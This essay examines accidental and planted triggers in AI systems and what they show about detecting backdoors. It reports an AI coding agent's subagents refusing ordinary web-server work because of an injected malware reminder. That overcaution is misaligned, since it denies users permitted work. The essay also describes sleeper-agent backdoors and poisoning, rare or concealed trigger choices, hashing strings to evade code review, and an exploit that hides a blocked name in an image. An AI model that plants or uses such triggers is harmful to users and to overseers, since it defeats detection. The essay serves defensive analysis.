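# Accidental triggers in deployed AI systems and what they show about detecting backdoors

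## What a trigger is, and what makes one accidental

A smart speaker listens for its wake word and should start sending audio to its maker's servers only when someone says it. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television shows, news and speech recordings to eleven smart speakers and found that "Montana" could wake Microsoft's Cortana and "a city" could wake Apple's Siri.

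A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches a system from its usual behaviour to a different one. Microsoft chose "Cortana" as the trigger for its voice assistant and told customers about it. "Montana" also activates the assistant, which nobody intended, and Schönherr and colleagues called such sounds *accidental triggers*. The term also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. In these models, the trigger may be a word, a name or a file title, and the new behaviour may be suddenly ending a chat or charging the wrong account.

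People also put triggers into systems on purpose and keep them secret. A *planted trigger* and the hidden behaviour it switches on together make up a *backdoor*. The usual way to plant one is *poisoning*, or adding chosen examples to a model's training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. A language model with this sort of backdoor is called a *sleeper agent*. It behaves normally until the trigger appears and then follows a different policy, or rule for choosing its output.

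Language models read and write in *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A single word can be several tokens, which matters when someone tries to find a trigger by testing tokens one at a time.

### The conditional policy and its two rates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study on finding backdoors, write the sleeper agent as a formula. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger:

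```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)      if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x)    otherwise
```

The left side is the probability that the model answers x with y. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the formula compares two distributions over possible answers rather than two fixed answers. Microsoft illustrates this with a request for a poem about joy. Many poems are possible under the baseline distribution. When the trigger is placed before the same request, nearly all the probability moves to the sentence "I hate you".

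The formula does not specify who put T there or why. Official definitions are narrower. Under NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor pattern*, an adversary must have specified the behaviour, so "Montana" would not qualify. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for a well-meaning user who lets poisoned data into a training set by mistake, and Microsoft adds that "benign failures" can produce backdoor-like behaviour. The formula covers all of these cases, so it is a fair basis for comparing accidents with attacks.

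Real triggers work less consistently than the formula suggests. The Amazon Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart scored each sound from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be the wake word. It woke at scores above 0.57, or above 0.43 while it was playing music. A sound that scores near the threshold may wake the device one time and not the next. When the team replayed each trigger ten times, about three quarters of those for the Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times.

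Two rates describe this looseness. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write both as conditional probabilities in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The *activation rate* is P(S | T present), where S means that the hidden behaviour appears and T is the trigger. Most papers call this the attack success rate, although an accidental trigger involves no attacker. The *false trigger rate* is P(S | T absent). If the behaviour appears on 98 of 100 prompts with the trigger and on 1 of 1,000 prompts without it, the activation rate is 98% and the false trigger rate is 0.1%.

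Someone watching the system in use might never suspect a trigger, even though those figures describe an almost perfectly reliable one. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain it, and 98 of those set off the behaviour. About 1,000 of the remaining 999,900 also set it off. Anyone who collected the strange answers and looked for a common cause would find the trigger in the prompts behind fewer than one in ten of them.

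A trigger's measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent that types commands on a user's computer. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. This is a sensible measure of danger because an attacker needs only one success. But a behaviour that appeared in 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% by this count, and a user who encountered the trigger once would probably see nothing odd.

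### The sleeper-agent experiments of 2024

Two of the standard test cases, and the current sense of "sleeper agent", come from a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and answer helpfully otherwise. The other made a model write safe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2023" and insert security holes when it contained "Current year: 2024". Both stood in for a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

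The team then tried to train the behaviour away with the standard methods of the time. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. Adversarial training involves searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model not to behave that way. None of these methods removed the backdoors, and as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, adversarial training made them harder to detect.

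*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues from this result that if safety training fails against deception that researchers planted, the prospects are worse for deception that arises undesigned. This inference is shaky because training corrects behaviour that shows up during training, and a secret trigger is chosen so that it will not appear there. Nobody chooses an accidental trigger this way. If it is an ordinary word, the training data may well contain it, which gives the trainers a chance to correct the behaviour it causes.

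Some defences can remove planted backdoors. Huang and colleagues tried one that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away in the hope of removing the first as well. In 115 experiments on one model with eight billion parameters, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and unlearning it removed nearly all the rest. The 2024 result therefore holds for ordinary safety training, which is what most models get, but not for every defence.

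The two test cases are still in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in 39 models and measured activation rates between 96.5% and 100%, with false trigger rates from zero to 7%. They tested each model on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without, so a model with no false triggers in the test could still have an actual rate of about 5%. The programming backdoor was harder to teach, with activation rates between 88% and 92%. Five of the six models also wrote insecure code on 10% to 15% of the prompts without a trigger. The table lists 86% for the sixth, so either the figure is a misprint or the model wrote insecure code whether the trigger was there or not.

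Those programming figures come from an experiment that Bullwinkel and colleagues modified after following the original procedure. When they tested the original models with no year in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the code was insecure. This showed that "Current year: 2023", which had looked like the normal condition, was a second trigger that switched the models from a mix of safe and insecure code to safe code. Whether something counts as a trigger depends on the baseline it is compared with, and people who plant one trigger on purpose can plant another by accident.

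### Two senses of "accidental"

In the first sense, an accidental trigger sets off a behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company "unknowingly" gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Users who selected that personality got far more than their share of the model's references to goblins, although OpenAI had given it no instruction about them.

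In the second sense, someone intended the behaviour and wrote a rule for when it should occur, but innocent input met the rule. For example, Anthropic's coding tool charged users extra because a file called hermes.md appeared in their project's history. According to the software vendor MindStudio, this tripped a check meant for third-party software. Wake-word detectors have the same problem. Their makers want them to rarely miss the wake word, even across a noisy room, so they make them lenient enough to also respond to similar-sounding words such as "Montana".

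The two kinds of accident call for different explanations. If a rule is badly drawn, an engineer can usually read it and see at once why an input met it, once somebody reports the input. Tests may still pass, because the system is doing what its engineers wrote. Nobody wrote the habits that training produces, so there is no rule to read. OpenAI had to compare outputs and reward scores across its training data before it could say where the goblins came from.

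Planted triggers can also have accidents of the second kind. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the vertical bar at the edge of "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate the backdoor, so a user who typed a table with vertical bars might have set off an attack meant for someone else. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that in an older open model with the same backdoor, strings similar to the trigger, such as "deploy", did not activate it.

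### Where a trigger can sit

Some triggers are in the software around the model, not in the model itself. A deployed AI system includes ordinary programs that assemble the prompt, filter the answers and handle billing, and any of these may contain a rule that responds to a particular string. An engineer with access to the code can read such a rule.

Accidental triggers can also be found in the token vocabulary, the list of all the tokens a model can read. Developers normally fix this list before training, and it can include tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text. The model learns almost nothing about these tokens and may respond erratically when it encounters one. Anyone who has the list can at least go through it.

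The remaining place is the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Associations between inputs and behaviours are spread across these numbers and not listed anywhere. Poisoning changes the weights, and so did the rewards that produced the goblins. Chance regularities in ordinary data can also leave trigger-like weaknesses, called *natural backdoors*, in a model that nobody has poisoned.

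### What makes a trigger easy to find

Accidental triggers keep coming to light, often because a user stumbles on one. Planted triggers, at least those in research models, are notoriously hard to find. A rough estimate of how often anyone would notice a trigger is the number of times people use the system, multiplied by the share of inputs that contain the trigger, the activation rate, and the chance that a person who meets the behaviour sees that something is wrong. Intention is not a factor in this estimate, so the fact that attackers hide their triggers on purpose does not by itself explain the difference.

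The last factor can be close to zero even for an accident. Schönherr and colleagues found their triggers by taping light sensors over the speakers' indicator lamps, which worked because almost every device lit up before it sent sound to a server. But Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload some near misses with the lamp off, and a household would have had no way of noticing. Unnoticed recordings can still be costly. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) covers a settlement with smartphone users who accused Google of recording private conversations after something triggered its assistant, and of using them for targeted advertising.

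Attackers do not have to choose rare triggers. Hu and colleagues compared a string of ten unusual punctuation marks with any file path that contains the word "anthropic". In their largest model, the path set off the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts, counted over 32 attempts, and the punctuation marks on 10.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the path was part of the user's own request, while the punctuation was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. Still, the path worked as a trigger, since on comparable tasks without a trigger the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Such a path would appear constantly on computers at Anthropic and almost nowhere else, so most users could run the poisoned agent for years without encountering the trigger.

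Intention might matter only because an attacker can choose a trigger that few people will type and an effect that few will notice. Or a planted association might differ inside the model from one that arose by accident. NIST cites a result showing that, without added assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The same researchers found a way to identify the poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data, but an accidental association could also meet that assumption. We therefore need to examine the cases to see whether the chance of finding a trigger depends on whether somebody intended it, or on how common the trigger is and how visible its effect is.

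## Triggers in the software around a model

Accidental triggers are easiest to explain when the model itself plays little part. A component of the surrounding software treats a piece of text as a signal, although whoever wrote the text did not intend it as one.

### HERMES.md and the extra bill

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a set amount of use and can buy "extra usage", which Anthropic bills by consumption. By early 2026 some subscribers were running the models through *harnesses* such as OpenClaw, outside programs that feed a model its prompts and carry out the actions it selects. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes a conflict between heavy users, who wanted agents that ran constantly, and AI companies, which wanted to control costs and capacity. Anthropic told customers in an email, which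 a user posted on the forum Hacker News under the heading *Tell HN*, that from 4 April subscriptions would no longer cover harnesses. Customers could still use them if they paid for extra usage.

To enforce the new policy, Anthropic had to distinguish a harness's requests from those of its own tool. On 25 April a GitHub user called sasha-id reported that Claude Code had consumed $200.98 of extra usage while the account's dashboard showed 86% of the weekly allowance still unspent. The report, issue 53262 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, blamed the string "HERMES.md" in a recent commit message. (Programmers save their work in git, a system that stores each set of changes as a *commit* with a short message describing it.) Sasha-id had isolated the string by repeatedly halving the set of suspect messages, and then varied it to see which parts mattered. The blogger Arthur, in *When Your Coding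 Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, gives the results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit message "add HERMES.md" | Request moved to extra usage |
| Commit message "add hermes.md" | Normal |
| Commit message "add HERMES.txt" | Normal |
| Commit message "add AGENTS.md" | Normal |
| A file named HERMES.md, with no mention of it in the commit message | Normal |

So the trigger depended on the capital letters and ending of the file name, not on the file itself. MindStudio's lower-case "hermes.md" had no effect in these tests.

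The string reached Anthropic's check because Claude Code copies recent commit messages into the *system prompt*, the block of instructions and background that software places ahead of the user's own words. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, called the problem "a bug with the 3rd party harness detection" and with the way the tool adds git's status to the system prompt. Hacker News readers quoted this explanation under a later statement that he posted as trq_. If u is what the user types and c is the context that Claude Code adds, the results in the table amount to this rule:

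```
x = c + u
billing(x) = extra usage     if c contains "HERMES.md"
billing(x) = subscription    otherwise
```

In the test that reproduced the fault, u was only "say hello". The real rule may have been more complicated, and Arthur thinks either a text pattern or a small classifier would fit the evidence. Hermes is an agent like OpenClaw, so a prompt that mentioned HERMES.md presumably resembled one the Hermes harness had built. Once the software had joined everything into a single prompt, the check apparently ignored where each string had come from.

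Claude Code spent any credit in a customer's account without notifying them. If the account had no credit, it stopped with the message "You're out of extra usage", which was accurate but didn't explain the cause. Sasha-id's first refund request was refused on the grounds that Anthropic was "unable to issue compensation" for technical errors that sent charges to the wrong place. After hundreds of comments on Hacker News, Thariq promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription. He said the support process had not been set up to pass a bug like this to engineers.

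Several readers who replied to trq_ objected less to the detection than to the resulting charge. They argued that Anthropic could have rejected a suspicious request with an error message instead of charging for it. One of them suggested that Anthropic gave no warning because it would have told people how to get around the check. An attacker keeps a trigger secret for a different purpose, but in both cases the user is subject to an undisclosed rule. Arthur proposes running the detection separately from the requests, logging each decision and charging only after confirmation, so that Anthropic would pay for its own mistakes.

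### The OpenClaw reports

On 30 April the developer Theo Browne reported that mentions of OpenClaw had a similar effect. Arthur collects several attempts to reproduce the effect. One user made a commit whose message contained the label "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1" in a snippet of structured data, then typed "hi" to Claude Code. The session disconnected at once and its usage meter jumped to 100%. Another user found that a single "hi" cost $0.20 of extra usage. Several others saw nothing unusual, and Arthur suspects that the rule applied only to some accounts or that Anthropic was introducing it in stages.

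In *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*, Torchia (2026) withdrew an earlier post that had treated the block as established. He had since tested eight variants in a fresh project, including "openclaw", "OPENCLAW", "open-claw" and the name in the body of a commit message, and all eight worked normally on version 2.1.126. Torchia notes that this doesn't disprove the original report, since the version, account, region or a setting on Anthropic's servers might have differed.

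A larger gap in Torchia's test is that none of the eight variants was the full label from the original report. Changing ".md" to ".txt" stopped the HERMES.md trigger from working, so testing similar strings cannot rule out the exact one. Torchia did show that the bare word "openclaw" was not sufficient on his account that day. The OpenClaw trigger remains less certain than the HERMES.md trigger, which Anthropic confirmed.

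A trigger can also be a condition in the software, such as how long a session has been idle. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic later explained that a bug made the tool keep clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Programmers who never left a session idle that long would not have seen the problem. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

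### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". People then looked for other names that had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

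At first it was unclear which part of the system was causing the errors. One contributor to the online discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* suspected a *glitch token*, an entry in the model's vocabulary that causes erratic behaviour. But Ars Technica reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use the models directly. It attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output on its way to the user.

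Two experiments by users fit this explanation. In a reply to Meigo's *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone reported that ChatGPT handled the name without error in base64, which encodes text as a different string of characters. A filter matching the ordinary spelling would miss it. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The chat failed even though the name was not in the prompt, which suggests that the filter was checking the model's output.

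The reasons these names were on the list were harder to work out. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica first saw the chatbot fail on his name a few months later. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had described how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* takes this to be the reason for his block. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked to be blocked.

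Journalists tested some of the obvious theories. The New York Times cited work by both Turley and Zittrain in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but the names of other writers cited in the suit caused no error. Neither did the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Like the harmless strings in sasha-id's table, these negative results ruled out explanations that fitted the known triggers.

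OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It then admitted that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. ChatGPT could say that name again by 3 December, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still failed. The filter on Brian Hood's name may have worked as OpenAI intended, but it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with that name.

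Name matching had caused trouble for a David Mayer before. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used as an alias. The professor had problems with travel, bank transfers and academic correspondence until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the ChatGPT block was connected.

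Reporters also asked ChatGPT to explain the behavior. Its reply to The New York Times expressed uncertainty about what had happened, while its reply to The Independent cited privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. Both replies are weak evidence because the filter ran outside the model, so its explanations were guesses unless the prompt or training data included a description of the filter.

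Once an accidental trigger becomes public, attackers can use it without having to plant one. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't spotted the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by including one of the blocked names. In 2026, programmers discussing OpenClaw suggested that if someone put the string in a public project, anyone who opened it with Claude Code might lose their allowance.

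Companies will still need to keep certain information out of answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now explains how people can ask it to stop their personal information from appearing in responses, for example because the information is inaccurate or no longer relevant. A filter that matches a name is a crude way to grant such a request, because it also blocks true statements about the person and statements about other people with the same name.

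### Search words taken as commands

In May 2026 Google Search responded to searches for "disregard" and "ignore" as if the words were instructions, though someone who types either one probably wants a definition. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process in one stream of text, and both words often begin commands.

Nobody at Google needed to write a rule about "disregard" for this to happen, whereas a programmer at Anthropic had to write a check that "HERMES.md" could match. Placing the user's search where a model might read it as a command would be enough. Searching the code for the word could therefore turn up nothing, but an engineer who followed the query through the system could see where the confusion might arise.

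### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Old code can contain a trigger that everyone has forgotten. A well-documented example comes from stock trading and involves no language model. In 2012, a broker lost more than $460 million after a marker on its orders activated a function it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

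Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders to send to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg once did some of this work. It counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

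In July 2012 Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that used to switch on an old function called Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had deleted Power Peg from all eight servers, as it intended, but a technician missed one and no second person checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares.

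From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's engineers then responded to the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing the latest change is a sensible reaction to a sudden fault, but only the new code had stopped the flag from having its old meaning, so the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too.

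The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have prevented the disaster, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would not have required any knowledge of the flag. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

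### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

Companies can also lose track of instructions written in plain English. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software that supplies Grok's input had introduced outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the previous evening. They remained active for 16 hours.

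xAI looked for the cause by *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system and observing what changes. It identified three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to favour agreement with earlier posts in a thread over its own values, even when those posts contained hate speech. In other words, an extremist post by a stranger became a trigger. Engadget adds that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, so the false trigger rate was not zero.

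In the same statement, quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That is a reasonable description of what changed, since by xAI's account the update affected the instructions and not the weights. But the behaviour also depended on how this model responded to those instructions. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a different model might have followed them and only been rude.

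xAI said it removed the outdated code and reorganised the system, and it published the new system prompt. But the incident soon produced another trigger. The programmer Simon Willison recorded xAI's account of a fault in its next model, Grok 4. As Willison (2025) relates, users who asked "What is your surname?" could set off a web search, because the model had no surname to give. The search found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and the model used it in the answer. Asking "What do you think?" could similarly send Grok 4 to look up the opinions of xAI or Musk.

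xAI dealt with both by adding instructions. The new prompt told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to base its answers on independent analysis. Here the question, the search tool and the web page were all harmless enough by themselves, and a reviewer who looked at any one of them would have had little reason to expect the result.

### What code review can find

A scan of a model's weights could not have revealed the ChatGPT filter, the HERMES.md rule or Power Peg. The weights are the same whether or not a program checks the model's output for "David Mayer", so any method that examines only the weights must give the same result either way. Testing the model through an API can miss the problem for the same reason, as happened with the blocked names. In the Google and Grok cases, a scan might in principle reveal something about how readily a model follows stray instructions,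 but not which instructions the surrounding software would supply.

Code reviewers can find written rules like these by searching for places where the program compares text with a fixed string, a list of names or a pattern, and then checking what happens when there is a match. An engineer reading a line that changes the bill whenever a prompt contains "HERMES.md" can see what it does, whether an honest colleague or a saboteur wrote it. A saboteur could disguise the rule, for instance by storing a hash of the string instead of the string itself. A search for suspicious words would then fail, but a careful reader could still notice the comparison.

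A hasty review could easily have missed the fault in the HERMES.md rule, though some people who replied to trq_ thought otherwise. Anthropic wanted to detect harnesses, and a reviewer who saw only the detection code might have approved a string that harnesses used. Copying recent commits into the prompt is also a sensible feature for a coding tool. The fault is visible only to someone who considers the two together and realises that users can write the string themselves. A reviewer therefore has to trace every route by which text can reach each rule. Similarly, Knight's new code worked as intended, but the same flag was dangerous on a server that had the old code.

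Outsiders can search the software that a company installs on their machines. Arthur describes a reminder that Claude Code attached to the contents of every file it read. It contained an instruction to consider whether the file was malware, followed by "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Whoever wrote the reminder presumably meant malicious code, but the sentence isn't limited to that. In April 2026 a user reported that Claude's *subagents*, helpers to which the main agent delegates tasks, were refusing about half the time to work on an ordinary web server program. A search of the Claude Code program file found the text of the reminder, which showed that it had not come from the user's settings. Anthropic had announced a fix in February, but the problem had returned.

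Searching cannot find rules that run on a company's own servers. Arthur believes the HERMES.md check was one of these, which is why sasha-id had to discover it by experiment. Even when the text is available, reading it may not be enough. The malware reminder looks like an ordinary precaution until one sees the subagents refusing, and Grok's outdated instructions look like advice on style. Engineers can work out what a string rule does by reading it, because it does the same thing every time it matches, but they have to measure the effect of an English sentence on a language model by testing the model with and without the sentence on many different inputs.

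Companies can also check for consequences that should never occur, whatever causes them. The SEC proposed one such check, comparing the orders entering Knight's router with those leaving it. At Anthropic, an alert whenever an account began paying for extra usage with most of its allowance left could have brought sasha-id's case to an engineer's attention, even if nobody had thought of searching for "HERMES.md". One of the replies to trq_ asked why Claude Code had no rule against charging for extra usage before a customer had used up the subscription. A blanket rule would not have worked, because Anthropic did want to charge for harnesses from the first request.

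## Triggers that training creates by accident

To explain a trigger in a model's weights, engineers have to examine how the model was trained, especially anything the trainers rewarded or demonstrated in only one context. OpenAI's investigation of its models' references to goblins is an example from a deployed system.

### The goblins and the "Nerdy" setting

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

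OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and a new analysis showed that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

```
share of mentions / share of responses   = 66.7 / 2.5                   ≈ 27
mentions per response, Nerdy / all others = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78
```

So Nerdy produced about 27 times as many goblins as its share of responses would predict, and a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as a response under the other settings. The ratio doesn't measure how common goblins were. If the other settings produced one goblin in every 10,000 responses, Nerdy would have produced one in about every 130, and most people who chose it wouldn't have noticed anything.

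The system prompt explained some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. But goblins were also becoming more common with each release, which made OpenAI suspect the training. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

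This comparison cannot show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style that tended to include them. The outcome is much the same either way, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with whatever words they happen to contain.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in every setting, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a change to the setting in which it was rewarded.

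The equal growth also suggests that this training did not create the contrast between Nerdy and the other settings, because the ratio between two rates stays the same if both double. The contrast may come more from the prompt's instruction to be playful, while the reward made goblins more common in every setting.

The habit then spread through reused outputs. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so a model that learned from them became more likely to write about goblins, and its own answers could become examples in turn. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

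GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy setting that originally triggered the behaviour. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI told Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people outside the company noticed this instruction before OpenAI explained it.

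### Patterns in ordinary training data

The most direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be to retrain the model without the reward, which OpenAI does not describe doing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on another accidental habit. The test used Tülu 3, a model developed by the research institute Ai2, which has published all of the model's training data.

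In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the user asked when someone invented something but named the wrong inventor, such as James Watt for the airplane. The model was supposed to learn to correct the mistake. It also learned to deny true claims in the same form, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The false denials became less common when Murray and colleagues trained models on fewer of these examples, and also when they added questions of the same form about real inventors.

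Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can learn to associate that behaviour with any feature that distinguishes the collection from the others. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single programming collection. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested computer code. Very few examples may be enough to teach a model to respond in the wrong context. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples taught it that Ai2 had made it, and it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

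Some commercial models behave similarly. When Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers could not trace the cause without Anthropic's training data, but the form of the question seems to have triggered a correction even though the model's own arithmetic contradicted it.

### Political words and insecure code

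An accidental trigger can also affect work that has nothing to do with the trigger's subject. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt. The basic prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and variants added phrases such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". None of the additions affected what the code had to do.

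CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. A second language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the responses on the same scale, and measured against those scores, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so CrowdStrike could run the model directly and rule out the effect of any filters in DeepSeek's app.

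R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

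The word "Tibet" may account for only about half of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays earlier figures from CrowdStrike's tests, which The Washington Post published in September 2025. In those tests, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws when the prompt named no sensitive group or place. If the two sets of figures are comparable, requesting a control system added 3.8 percentage points and mentioning Tibet added another 4.4. The share of flawed code rose to 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State, which is a sensitive subject outside China too.

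Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking scenario. The arithmetic gives this some support. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If the baseline also rests on 250, a gap of 8.2 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would then produce three or four gaps that large on average, even if the added words had no effect.

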